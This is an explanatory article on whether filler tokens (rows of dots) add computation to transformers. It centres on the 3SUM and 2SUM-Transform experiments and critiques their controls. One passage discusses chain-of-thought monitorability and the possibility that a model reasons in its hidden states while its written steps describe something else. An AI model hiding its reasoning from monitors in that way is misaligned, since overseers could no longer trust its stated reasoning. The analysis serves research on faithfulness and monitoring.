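# Filler tokens and 3SUM: which problems repeated dots help a transformer solve

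## Transformers, chain of thought and filler tokens

Filler tokens are symbols with no bearing on a problem, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and a language model's answer. The model runs the same internal computation over each dot as over any other piece of text, and the results remain available when it produces its answer. Researchers have asked since 2022 whether a model can use that extra computation, and the first tests on large models were mostly negative. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, then showed that a small model can use dots to solve 3SUM, a search for three inputs that add up to zero. Without the dots, the same kind of model fails once the list of inputs grows long enough. The way information moves inside a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, explains why dots could make a difference.

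### How a transformer computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To produce a longer text, the model picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs again on the longer sequence.

Inside the model, each token position holds a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a fixed entry that the model looks up for that token, the token embedding. A stack of layers then updates it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at position *i* and layer *l*, leaving out some details of normalisation, as

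$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here *h* is the vector, and *a* and *f* are what the attention and feed-forward parts of the layer add to it. Since each layer only adds to the vector, the vector is a running sum of the embedding and the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets all the layers pass information to one another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers, while the model that Pfau and colleagues trained has four and uses vectors of 384 numbers.

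The feed-forward part of a layer processes each position separately, and the attention part moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For a given position, a head assigns a weight to every position it has access to, takes a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the given position's vector. At the word "it", for example, a head might put most of its weight on the noun that "it" refers to.

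Causal masking prevents an attention head from attending to later positions. The model learns by predicting the next token at every position of its training text, which would be pointless if a position could attend to the token it is supposed to predict. As a result, the first word of a question has no access to the rest of the question, however many layers the model has, and only the last position has access to the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this property of the last position to locate where a model performs its computation.

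Together, these rules determine which earlier results a computation can use. All positions pass through layer 5 at the same time, and attention in layer 5 reads the vectors that layer 4 produced at the same position or earlier ones. Suppose the model computes an intermediate result in layer 5 at the tenth token. Attention can carry that result to the eleventh token or the fiftieth, but only from layer 6 upwards. It cannot carry the result back to the ninth token, and no computation in layer 3 can use it at any position.

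### Three ways of answering

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with an arithmetic question. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have? The model in the illustration answers 27 when it must reply at once. When the prompt contains examples of worked solutions, the model writes out the steps and reaches 9. The same question can also come with dots in place of the steps.

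| Condition | Text between question and answer | What the text contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | None | Nothing |
| Chain of thought | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9 | The intermediate result 3, then the total |
| Filler tokens | . . . . . . . . . . . . | Nothing about apples |

When the model answers immediately, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition in the layers above the question. With a chain of thought, it can write down "3" after the subtraction and then use that written number in the addition. Filler tokens add no intermediate result to the text, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Whether dots would change the answer from 27 to 9 has to be tested, and depends on the model, its training and the kind of problem.

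### Width and depth

A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. For a model with four layers and a 12-token question, the grid has 48 cells, and any route from the question to the answer passes through four rows. Adding 20 dots after the question expands the grid to 32 columns and 128 cells, but it still has four rows. The dots therefore let the model do more things at the same time (width) without lengthening the longest sequence of steps in which each needs the result of the one before (depth).

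A transformer can perform a different computation at each dot, even though the dots are identical, because it also receives information about each token's position in the sequence. When searching a list, for instance, it could compare the first item with the second at one dot and the first with the third at the neighbouring dot. In the next layer, attention at later positions, including the one that produces the answer, can then collect the results.

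Filler tokens have to come after the question to help. Causal masking prevents dots at the start of the prompt from attending to anything after them, so they cannot help process a question that comes later. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this on large models that benefit from filler and found no gain on their tasks when the filler came before the question.

A written token also adds one column and no row, but the model chooses the token based on what it has computed at the top of the grid. The token then re-enters at the bottom as an embedding, where all the layers can work on it again. If the model writes twenty tokens before the answer, it makes 21 passes through the four layers, one for each token and one for the answer, and each pass can build on the result of the last. The longest sequence of dependent steps is then 21 × 4 = 84 layers instead of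 four. Dots also re-enter at the bottom if the model produces them itself. But a dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so when the number of dots is fixed in advance, they carry no result from the top of the grid back to the bottom.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) draw the same grid in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and also point out that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through written text. They infer that a sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought, where a person or another program can inspect it.

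Filler tokens add slightly to a transformer's depth if one counts elementary operations instead of layers. An attention head has to sum over all the positions it can see, and adding up *T* numbers two at a time takes about log₂ *T* rounds. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts these operations in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the upper limit on hidden sequential steps is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds 20 steps to a limit of more than 11,000. Those extra steps go into the summing, so for practical purposes a long row of dots leaves the depth of the computation unchanged.

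### Decomposition or extra computation

Chain of thought improves language models' performance on most benchmarks, sometimes greatly. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it more than doubled the score of the largest models. The written steps may help because of their content, which breaks a hard problem into easy ones and keeps the intermediate results available. Alternatively, they may help only because they give the model additional computation, which any other tokens in the same place would also have provided.

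The difference matters to anyone who reads a chain of thought to check on a model. If the benefit comes from the content of the steps, the text is at least part of the reasoning that led to the answer. But if it comes from the extra computation that more tokens allow, the model could be reasoning in its hidden vectors while the text describes something else. Filler tokens separate the two explanations because they allow the extra computation without supplying the content.

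Wei and colleagues ran the first such test in the same 2022 paper. They prompted two Google models, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and PaLM with 540 billion, to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character of the equation that solves the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as when the models answered immediately. They took this as evidence that additional computation alone does not explain why chain of thought works.

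In July 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reported a more thorough test. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, trained to be a helpful assistant, and eight multiple-choice tasks ranging from primary-school science to algebra and formal logic. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced the reasoning with a string of "..." tokens, varying its length in steps of five from zero to the length of the longest chain in the sample. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tasks. It fell slightly with longer strings on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had not been trained on such strings.

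The finding that dots cannot replace reasoning rests largely on the algebra problems of AQuA, the only one of the eight tasks where real chains of thought raised accuracy by more than five percentage points, from 28% to 43%. On the easier of two sets of science questions, the model already scored 96% without any reasoning, and on HellaSwag, a text-completion task, chain of thought lowered the score by almost five points. Algebra word problems also tend to need their steps done in order, and dots don't help with that because they add no depth to the computation.

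Pfau and colleagues cite one other null result from 2023, a post by Kshitij Sachan. Sachan found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on math problems with filler than without it. The filler was mostly familiar sequences, such as counting or the letters of the alphabet. GPT-4 was a partial exception, gaining about ten percentage points on GSM8K but showing no clear improvement in addition, greatest common divisors or quadratic sequences. Sachan also tried the older GPT-3 models on a range of reasoning tasks and found no benefit.

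These findings hold for the models of that period but may not hold for language models in general. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics rose from 45% to 51% when it had filler before an otherwise immediate answer. Brauer and colleagues also found gains from filler in openly available models.

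In early 2024, the evidence still suggested that dots did not help, but Pfau and colleagues saw two gaps in it. A model may fail to benefit from dots because its architecture prevents it or because it never learned how, and tests on finished commercial models cannot show which. It was also unclear whether anyone had tried a task on which dots should help. The three researchers, all at New York University (Bowman had also worked on the Lanham study), released their paper in April 2024 and published it at the Conference on Language Modeling that year. They trained a small model from scratch, with 34 million parameters, on artificial problems they designed.

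"Let's Think Dot by Dot" argues that additional tokens can help a transformer compute, regardless of their content. On suitable problems, the model tested matches or nearly matches its own chain-of-thought accuracy with only dots, and does much worse when it has to answer immediately. However, the dots do not take the model beyond TC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and the model learned to use them only from a special kind of training data. The problem also had to involve more comparisons than a small transformer could fit into an immediate answer, and those comparisons had to be independent so that the model could make them in parallel at many positions.

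## The 3SUM task and an algorithm that runs on dots

Pfau and colleagues chose a version of 3SUM in which every input is a short tuple of digits. The model receives a list of tuples, *x*₀ to *x*ₙ, and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit. If each tuple has *d* digits, the answer is True when there are three different indices *i*, *j* and *k* such that

$$x_i + x_j + x_k = \mathbf{0} \pmod{10}, \qquad x_i, x_j, x_k \in \mathbb{Z}_{10}^d$$

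The tuples are added digit by digit without carrying, keeping only the last digit of each result, so 7 + 3 gives 0. The bold zero stands for a tuple of *d* zeros. The same three tuples must sum to zero in every digit. For example, 12, 34 and 65 do not match, because their first digits sum to 10, which becomes 0, but their second digits sum to 11, which becomes 1. The number of tuples, *N* = *n* + 1, is the length of the problem, and *d* is its dimension.

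The name comes from the classical problem of deciding whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that sum to zero under ordinary addition. The textbook algorithm takes time proportional to *n*², and decades of research produced only slight improvements. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, report that the hypothesis is false. Their algorithm, which the AI model Claude discovered, takes time of order *n*^1.9992 for integers of polynomial size. This result has no direct bearing on the experiments with dots, because it concerns total running time on very long lists. The experiments used lists of at most 14 tuples, and a transformer is limited by how much computation it can fit into a few layers.

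A closer relative is Match3, which Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky devised in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) to study what attention can and cannot compute. Match3 takes a list of whole numbers and looks for triples that sum to 0 modulo a large number *M*. It outputs a 1 for each input that belongs to such a triple and a 0 for each that doesn't, whereas 3SUM has a single output for the whole list. Match3 also allows a triple to use the same input more than once, so any input of 0 would match through 0 + 0 + 0. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) therefore excludes 0 from the inputs in its version of the task.

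An attention head scores one position against another, so Sanford and colleagues regard attention as an operation on pairs. They proved that a single attention layer cannot solve Match3 efficiently. For similar reasons, Pfau and colleagues expected 3SUM to be too hard for a transformer to answer immediately.

### Solving an example through pair sums

The paper's example is the list A01 B10 C73 D27, in which the letters label the four tuples. One way to solve it is to add up each of the four possible triples. Another is to add up each pair and find the third tuple that would bring the total to zero. For instance, A and B sum to 11, so the third tuple would have to be 99.

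| Pair | Sum modulo 10 | Third tuple needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

C and D sum to 90, because 7 + 2 = 9 and 3 + 7 = 10. The missing tuple is therefore 10, which is B, so the answer is True. The rows for B + C and B + D lead to the same triple. Every triple contains three pairs, so a search through all pairs finds each solution three times, although once would be enough.

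### From written sums to dots

The parallel chain of thought is a written version of this table. In its simplest form, it lists the sums in alphabetical order of their pairs, "11 74 28 83 37 90", and then gives the answer, "ANS True". The text that Pfau and colleagues used for training also labels each sum with its pair. If a third tuple completes the pair, the text is supposed to give that tuple's letter in place of the sum. For the list A05 B75 C22 D13, the solution starts with "AB 70 AC 27" and ends with "CD B", because C and D sum to 35 and B is 75. (The printed sample applies this rule only to the last pair. B + C and B + D also complete the triple, but there the sample shows the sums.)

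None of these entries depends on an earlier one. The sum for B and D requires only the original tuples B and D, so all six sums can be computed in parallel. The researchers also wrote instance-adaptive solutions to the same problems, in which later steps depend on earlier results.

In the filler version of a problem, dots replace the written solution, so if the model uses pair sums, it has to compute them in the residual stream at the dots.

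The written solutions in the training data were shorter than the samples above because the researchers randomly dropped characters to save time. For example, "AB 70" could become "A 7". This cuts the time for each training step by up to a factor of *d* but hardly changes what the model has to compute. The model cannot predict which of the two digits will remain, so its best strategy is to divide its probability equally between 7 and 0, which requires the whole sum.

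### How the tuples enter the model

Pfau and colleagues gave the model each tuple as a single vector of zeros and ones, rather than as the ordinary text a language model would normally read, in which a tuple such as C73 might take three tokens. The vector has ten slots for each digit, one for every value from 0 to 9, and further slots that mark the tuple's place in the list. For *N* tuples of *d* digits, its size is roughly 10*d* + *N*, or 24 for a list of four two-digit tuples. The vector for C73 has ones in the slots for a first digit of 7, a second digit of 3, and third place in the list. It is called a multi-hot vector because it has several ones. A linear layer, learned during training, turns it into the 384 numbers that the transformer works with. The dots and the written solutions enter as ordinary tokens.

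This encoding makes the task easier. Each tuple occupies a single position, so attention does not have to gather its digits from neighbouring tokens. The tuple's vector keeps the digits in separate slots and includes the tuple's place in the list. Training also penalises the model only for errors in the text after the input tuples.

The researchers acknowledge that the encoding is not standard and explain that it reduced the computing they needed. If every digit were a separate token, the input would take up more positions, giving the model more room to compute even without dots. They estimate that, for tuples of *d* digits, the lists would then have to be √(2*d*) times as long to produce the same gap between filler and immediate answers, which would take two to four times as much computing. With three digits per tuple, a list of 12 would become a list of about 29. The experiments therefore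 test dots on inputs that are already separated and labelled, and a model that reads ordinary text would have to do that preparation itself.

### The algorithm, layer by layer

Pfau and colleagues propose an algorithm that would solve 3SUM using dots. It needs three layers, and their model has four. The paper describes what each layer would do but doesn't specify the exact attention weights, though the input encoding suggests a simple way to carry out each step.

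**Layer 1 adds up the pairs.** Each dot attends to the two tuples of one pair. In the example with four tuples, the sixth dot would attend to C73 and D27. If an attention head puts half its weight on each, the dot receives the average of their vectors. Of the ten slots for the first digit, those for 7 and 2 then contain one half each. The feed-forward part of the layer can convert this pattern into a 9, and the 3 and 7 of the second digit into a 0. The sixth dot now holds the sum 90, and the other five dots have computed their sums in parallel.

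**Layer 2 searches for the third tuple.** Each dot attends to the list again, this time to find a tuple that would complete its pair. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. The query at the sixth dot can encode the missing tuple, 10, and the key at each input can encode that input's digits. The comparison then counts the matching digits, which is two for B and none for A, C or D. The head puts nearly all its weight on B and brings B's digits to the dot, where the feed-forward part adds 10 to 90 and gets 00. At the first dot, the missing tuple is 99, which is not in the list, so the total there is not 00.

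The search must also exclude the two tuples already in the pair. Suppose the inputs have one digit and a pair consists of 4 and 2. The sum is 6 and the missing number is another 4, but the 4 in the pair cannot count twice. Since the input vectors include each tuple's position in the list, the head can give a lower score to the members of its own pair.

A single layer can do this kind of search. Sanford and colleagues showed that one attention head, with feed-forward processing before and after it, can solve Match2, the version of their task that involves pairs instead of triples. Once a dot holds the sum of two tuples, the model only has to find one partner for that sum.

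In **layer 3**, the position that produces the answer attends to all the dots and checks whether any of them holds 00. If at least one does, the answer is True, and otherwise it is False.

In the first two layers, the dots attend only to the input tuples, which causal masking allows because the tuples come before all the dots. No dot depends on another dot's result. A longer list requires more dots, but the algorithm still uses three layers.

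Sachan's 2023 post, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, outlines a similar approach to finding greatest common divisors, with a different candidate divisor at each filler position. But GPT-4 showed no clear improvement on that task, so a model does not necessarily use a parallel algorithm just because one exists. The model trained on 3SUM may also have learned a different procedure from the one Pfau and colleagues describe. They present their algorithm as one that dots make possible, and they did not trace its steps inside the trained model.

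### How each dot gets its pair

The dots are identical, so the model has to work out which pair to add at each dot from the dot's position alone, such as A and B at the first and C and D at the sixth. In the written solution, the labels also help, since "AD" always follows "AC" in a list of four.

For lists of one fixed length, the model could learn these assignments individually, because the sixth dot after a list of four would always stand for C and D. A rule that works for lists of any length needs some arithmetic. One option is to provide *N*² dots, number them from zero, and divide each dot's number by *N*. The quotient is the index of the first tuple, and the remainder is the index of the second. In a list of 14, dot number 31 would add *x*₂ and *x*₃, because 31 = 2 × 14 + 3.

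Pfau and colleagues say it is unclear whether a transformer with the usual position encodings can compute such remainders at every position. They avoided part of this difficulty by adding extra position information to the inputs and the written solutions. The algorithm therefore relies on information that a model reading ordinary text may not have.

### How much work the dots save

A search through every triple checks *N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)/6 combinations, which grows with the cube of the length. The algorithm works with only the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which grows with the square. It can do this because the sum of two tuples determines what the third must be, so it can look up the third directly instead of trying each remaining tuple.

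| Length | Triples | Pairs | Pairs per input position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 28 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 220 | 66 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 364 | 91 | 6.5 |

In the example with four tuples, there are more pairs than triples, so working through pairs saves nothing. At length 14, there are four times as many triples as pairs, and at length 100 there are almost 33 times as many. The dimension does not affect these counts, because an extra digit means more to add and compare for each pair but no additional pairs. Pfau and colleagues therefore set the number of dots by the length alone.

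On an ordinary computer, a program can store the inputs in a hash table, which finds a given value in about the same time however many values it holds. With one lookup per pair, the whole search takes quadratic time. The transformer uses attention instead, and an attention head scores every input to find the right one. For 14 tuples, the pair at each of the 91 dots has to be compared with the 12 other tuples, which makes 1,092 comparisons, or three for each triple. The total arithmetic is therefore still cubic, but all the comparisons happen at the same time within a single layer, and only the number of positions has to grow with the number of pairs.

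The model trained on lists of 14 had 184 dots, about two for each pair, probably because the shortened written solution uses two tokens per pair, a label and a sum. That would come to 182. The paper also describes the number of dots as *N*², which would be 196. By either count, the model had more dots than the algorithm needs.

Without dots, the model would have to compute the pair sums at the positions of the tuples themselves. Each position can attend to all earlier tuples, so it could add its own tuple to each of them. At length 14, that is 6.5 sums per position on average and 13 at the last, and each position would have to hold all its sums in one vector of 384 numbers.

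Sanford and colleagues describe an easier version of Match3 that avoids this crowding. Two of the three numbers must be neighbours in the list, so there are only about as many relevant pairs as inputs. One layer can add each number to its neighbour, and the next can look for the third number, without extra tokens. In 3SUM, any two numbers can form a pair, so the number of sums per position rises with the length of the list. At length 6, the average is only 2.5 sums per position, and the small model can still learn the task without dots.

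## Accuracy with and without dots on the two tasks

By length 12, the small model no longer learns 3SUM without dots. For lists of 12 three-digit tuples, Pfau and colleagues report 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without. They also report a gap on 2SUM-Transform, a task in which the model counts matching pairs but the instructions for reading the input come only at its end. Both results depend on how the researchers trained the two versions of the model, and interpreting the 66% requires knowing how often a guess would be right.

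### The model and its training

The model is a scaled-down Llama, one of Meta's family of open language models, with four layers and six attention heads per layer. The researchers trained it from scratch on 10 million problems and tested it on another 2,000. With that many test problems, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gap of 34 points.

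In the experiment on length, the two conditions differed in more than the dots:

| | With dots | Without dots |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Half with dots, half with parallel worked solutions | Immediate answers only |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 5 | 25 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Gradient clipping | 1 | 0.5 |

Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero during training, and gradient clipping limits the size of each update. Pfau and colleagues began with standard, untuned values for both. These values made training without dots unstable, with sudden jumps in the model's error, so the researchers chose stricter ones for that condition.

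The model without dots processed 250 million examples over 25 epochs. The model with dots processed 50 million, only half of which contained dots. But at length 12 its examples ran to more than 150 tokens, compared with about 15 for an immediate answer, so it still processed roughly twice as many tokens.

For each run, the researchers report the highest score from any epoch. Choosing the best of several scores on the same test problems makes a result look slightly better than it is. This favours the condition without dots, which had 25 scores to choose from instead of five.

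### Longer lists

In the first experiment, every tuple had three digits and only the length of the list changed. At length 6, the model learned the task with or without dots. As the lists grew to 12 tuples, accuracy stayed at 100% with dots and fell to 66% without.

The short lists serve as a control. A model might fail at 3SUM without dots because it cannot interpret the input vectors, never learns to add modulo 10, or gets too little training signal from a True or False answer. Each of these problems would also affect lists of six tuples. Since the model can learn to solve those lists from answers alone, its failure on longer lists must be related to their size. Between length 6 and length 12, the number of input positions doubles, but the number of triples rises from 20 to 220.

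The control does not show whether the model is unable to represent an immediate answer at length 12 or only unable to learn one. The available theory does not rule out such an answer. Pfau and colleagues mention a rough calculation, based on the work of Sanford and colleagues, that a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for lists of up to 10,000 inputs. They consider this figure unrealistic because it ignores the difficulty of learning, but their own model is more than three times that size and failed on 12 inputs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training without dots did not find a solution, but weaker evidence that no solution exists.

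### What a score of 66% means

Pfau and colleagues describe 66% as "near-random" but do not report what share of the 3SUM answers are True. If half are True, guessing scores 50%, and the model has learned part of the task. It could score about 66%, for example, by finding a third of the matches and answering False to everything else. If two thirds are True, it could get the same score by always answering True.

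There are 1,000 possible three-digit tuples, so any given triple has a 1 in 1,000 chance of summing to zero. A random list of 12 tuples contains 220 triples, so it has about a 20% chance of having at least one match. If the test lists were random, a model could score about 80% by always answering False. A trained model would hardly do worse than that, so the researchers almost certainly added matches to some of the lists.

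The share of lists containing a match was probably about 50%, judging by a follow-up study. In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a model of the same size on 3SUM, using lists of seven three-digit tuples. He lists a "true instance rate" of 50% among his settings and describes the labels as balanced. He also altered some lists to break a match or create one, which makes the exact share harder to work out.

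If Pfau and colleagues gave half of their lists a match and filled the other half with random tuples, some of the random lists would contain a match by accident. Longer lists would be more likely to contain one.

| Length | Triples | Random lists with a match | Share of True answers if half the lists are given a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 2% | 51% |
| 8 | 56 | 5% | 53% |
| 10 | 120 | 11% | 56% |
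| 12 | 220 | 20% | 60% |
| 14 | 364 | 31% | 65% |

On this assumption, always answering True would score 60% at length 12, and the model's 66% would be only slightly better. Models trained on dots without any worked solutions scored about 71% at length 14, which Pfau and colleagues equate with the accuracy of immediate answers. It would be odd for a failing model to do better on longer lists unless guessing were also right more often there. By the same calculation, guessing would gain five points between lengths 12 and 14, which matches the difference between 66% and 71%.

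The model without dots had therefore probably learned very little at length 12, although only the actual share of True answers could confirm this. The gap between the two models does not depend on that share, because the model with dots had a reported accuracy of 100%.

*Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026), which compares kinds of attention on the related task Match3, uses a different modulus for each list length. Longer lists contain more triples, but a larger modulus makes each triple less likely to match by chance. The share of positive labels therefore stays close to half, which makes scores at different lengths easier to compare.

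### More digits per tuple

Dots helped most at length 12, where each problem took more than 150 tokens. Pfau and colleagues wondered whether a language model with dozens of layers would need an impractical number of dots to benefit. They therefore made the problems harder by adding digits to each tuple instead of lengthening the list, which kept the number of dots the same.

For lists of eight tuples, a gap between accuracy with and without dots appeared once the tuples had six digits. For lists of ten, three digits were enough. The total number of digits alone does not explain these thresholds, since ten three-digit tuples contain 30 digits and eight six-digit tuples contain 48. The number of tuples matters more than the number of digits in each because only additional tuples create new pairs.

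The cases with few digits are a second control. They have as many tuples and triples as the harder problems, so if the model can solve them without dots, the length of the list cannot be the only obstacle. In the simplest case, lists of ten single digits, a model trained without any intermediate tokens reached 100% accuracy.

That result is hard to interpret without the share of True answers. Ten digits form 120 triples, each with a 1 in 10 chance of summing to zero, so nearly every random list contains a match. A model could score close to 100% by always answering True unless the researchers deliberately included enough lists without a match. Such lists tend to be easy to recognise. For instance, a list with only odd digits never contains a match, because three odd digits can't add up to a multiple of ten. The six-digit problems don't have this issue, because a random list of eight six-digit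 tuples has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a match.

Pfau and colleagues conclude that dots can help on fairly short inputs if each item is complex enough. But at length 8, even their small model needed six-digit tuples to benefit from dots. They therefore doubt that adding whole numbers would be demanding enough for dots to help a large model, and suggest that natural-language tasks might be.

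### 2SUM-Transform

2SUM is the simpler task of counting the pairs of tuples that sum to zero in every digit:

$$N_{\text{sum}} = |\{x_i, x_j : x_i + x_j = \mathbf{0} \bmod 10\}|$$

According to Pfau and colleagues, a standard transformer can do this in a single pass, so dots would not be necessary. They made the task harder by disguising the tuples. They drew ten random shifts, each with its own offset for every digit of every tuple in the list. For each problem, they picked one shift, added its offsets to the tuples modulo 10, and named the shift in the last token of the input. The ten shifts are the same throughout the data, so the model can learn them during training and reverse the right one once it reaches that token.

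For example, in the tuples 12, 98 and 45, the first two sum to 00 without carrying, so the count is one. If the shift adds 35 to the first tuple, 10 to the second and 22 to the third, again without carrying, the model receives 47, 08 and 67, and no two of these sum to 00. Under a different shift, the same three inputs would represent different original tuples, which might have a different count.

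The last token specifies which of the ten shifts applies. Before that token, the model could compare the tuples under all ten shifts, but that takes ten times as many comparisons as using one. When the model has to answer immediately, causal masking means that only the last position has access to both the tuples and the shift.

The filler in this task repeats the disguised input with a dot after each tuple, as in "97 . 80 . 94 .". In the written solutions, the original tuples replace the dots. One example begins "17 08 84 73", where 17 and 84 are disguised tuples and 08 and 73 are the originals. Each tuple needs only two tokens, so the filler grows in proportion to the list's length, whereas in 3SUM it grows with the number of pairs.

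The repeated tuples come after the name of the shift, so the model can restore each one at its new position and then compare it with the others. Pfau and colleagues chose this filler to imitate a language model that repeats a question before answering it. They also see the task as a model for the common situation in which a question follows the long document it is about.

| Text between question and answer | Accuracy |
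|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Repeated input with dots | 93.6% |
| None | 78.7% |
| None, always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Chain of thought raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points over answering immediately, and filler tokens raised it by 14.9, or about 91% as much, which Pfau and colleagues round to 90%. The 1.5-point difference could be due to chance, since the two scores come from the same model on separate parts of the test set. If each part had 1,000 problems, differences of that size would be common even if the underlying accuracy were equal.

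At 78.7% accuracy, the model without filler can fairly be said to fail to solve the task, but it did better than the 63% it would score by always giving the most common answer. Pfau and colleagues argue that it learned little beyond the statistics of the answers, because models reach 75% within the first epoch and this one ended only slightly higher. Even reaching 75% requires using something in the input, though, and the paper does not identify what.

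The filler here also repeats each tuple at a position where the shift is already known. With dots alone, attention would first have to fetch the tuple from the original input. The result shows that extra positions after the question can help even if the text in them is redundant, but it doesn't show whether plain dots would have worked equally well on this task.

### Too many combinations or late information

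The two tasks need filler for different reasons. In 3SUM, the model can interpret each tuple as it reads it, so it can begin adding pairs before the end of the list. The difficulty is fitting so many sums into the input positions.

In 2SUM-Transform, a single pass can handle the number of combinations, but the shift needed to read the tuples comes after them, so the earlier positions can't help with the computation. If the shift came first, the model could restore each tuple as soon as it appeared, and filler should make little difference. Reordering the input would not help with 3SUM in the same way. Pfau and colleagues do not report a run with the shift first, which would have tested this explanation directly.

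Causal masking may also account for part of the gap in 3SUM. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) studied parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Their two-layer transformers with causal masking learned parity with filler tokens after the input and appeared unable to learn it without them. No part of the string changes the meaning of the rest, but the answer depends on every digit, and without filler only the last position can attend to them all. Similarly, the position of a tuple in the middle of a 3SUM list can attend to only half of the list, while every dot can attend to all of it. Training the 3SUM model without causal masking on the input would show how much the masking contributes.

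### Objections to the comparison

Apart from the dots, the clearest difference between the conditions is that the model with dots learned from parallel worked solutions in half of its training examples. In the experiment on length, the model without dots never saw a worked solution, so the gap in accuracy could come from the solutions instead of the dots.

Two other results suggest that worked solutions in the training data do not explain the improvement on their own. On 2SUM-Transform, Pfau and colleagues trained an immediate-answer model on a mixture that included worked solutions, and it did worse than the one trained on immediate answers alone. In the 3SUM experiment with lists of ten tuples, the model without dots had worked solutions in half of its training data but was still less accurate at three digits than the model with dots. Those solutions were instance-adaptive rather than parallel,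 so a stricter control would train the immediate-answer model on the same parallel solutions used for the filler model. Dots without any worked solutions did not help, so the improvement on 3SUM seems to require both dots and worked solutions.

For lists of eight tuples, the paper describes the "no-filler" model in two conflicting ways. The first is that Pfau and colleagues trained it on worked solutions and immediate answers and tested it on immediate answers, in which case the experiment measures what the dots add. The second is that they trained it on instance-adaptive solutions and dots and tested it with dots. Both models would then have dots, so the gap at six digits would reflect only the type of worked solution they learned from. The first description is more likely to be correct because it matches the caption for the results at length 10 and the label on the chart.

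Pfau and colleagues plotted the model's error over time and found that 25 epochs were enough for most of the runs without dots, but they acknowledge that this was probably too few for length 8 in the experiment on length. They had limited computing power and did not pursue it, since none of their claims depend on that result. The comparison at length 12 is unaffected, but the length at which dots start to matter is less certain. In the experiment on dimension, lists of eight tuples showed no gap in accuracy until the tuples had six digits. If the model there did answer correctly without dots, any shortfall at length 8 with three digits comes from the training and not from a limit on what the model can compute.

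The untuned settings raise a similar doubt about the longer lists. The researchers changed weight decay and clipping to help the model without dots and gave it five times as many epochs, but they used one learning rate throughout. A model that fails with one set of training settings may succeed with another, so a wider search would have made the failure at length 12 more convincing.

The reported scores on 2SUM-Transform are the best of five runs from different random starting points, because results varied considerably between runs. The best run is a reasonable measure of what a model can learn, but it gives little information about how reliably the model learns it. Without the other four scores, we can't tell whether a typical run with filler beats the best run without it. The experiments in *Beyond Pairwise Attention* instead use averages over three random starting points.

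All the results also come from a single model size. A deeper or wider transformer might solve 3SUM at length 12 without dots, so the thresholds at which dots begin to help apply only to this model. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) includes an experiment that varies the number of layers and the amount of training data, using lists of 16 numbers modulo 64 and balanced labels. Standard attention did worse than two designs whose computation grows with the cube of the length, even as data and depth increased. This suggests that finding triples is difficult for ordinary attention in general, even with a few more layers. However, those models had only about 1,000 parameters, compared with 34 million in Pfau and colleagues' model, and the experiment did not include filler tokens.

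## What the hidden states at the dots contain

Dots raise the small model's accuracy on 3SUM, but the scores alone do not show that it computes a pair sum at each dot, as in the algorithm that Pfau and colleagues propose. It could use the dots for a different kind of search. The dots could also help even if the model does none of the 3SUM computation at their positions.

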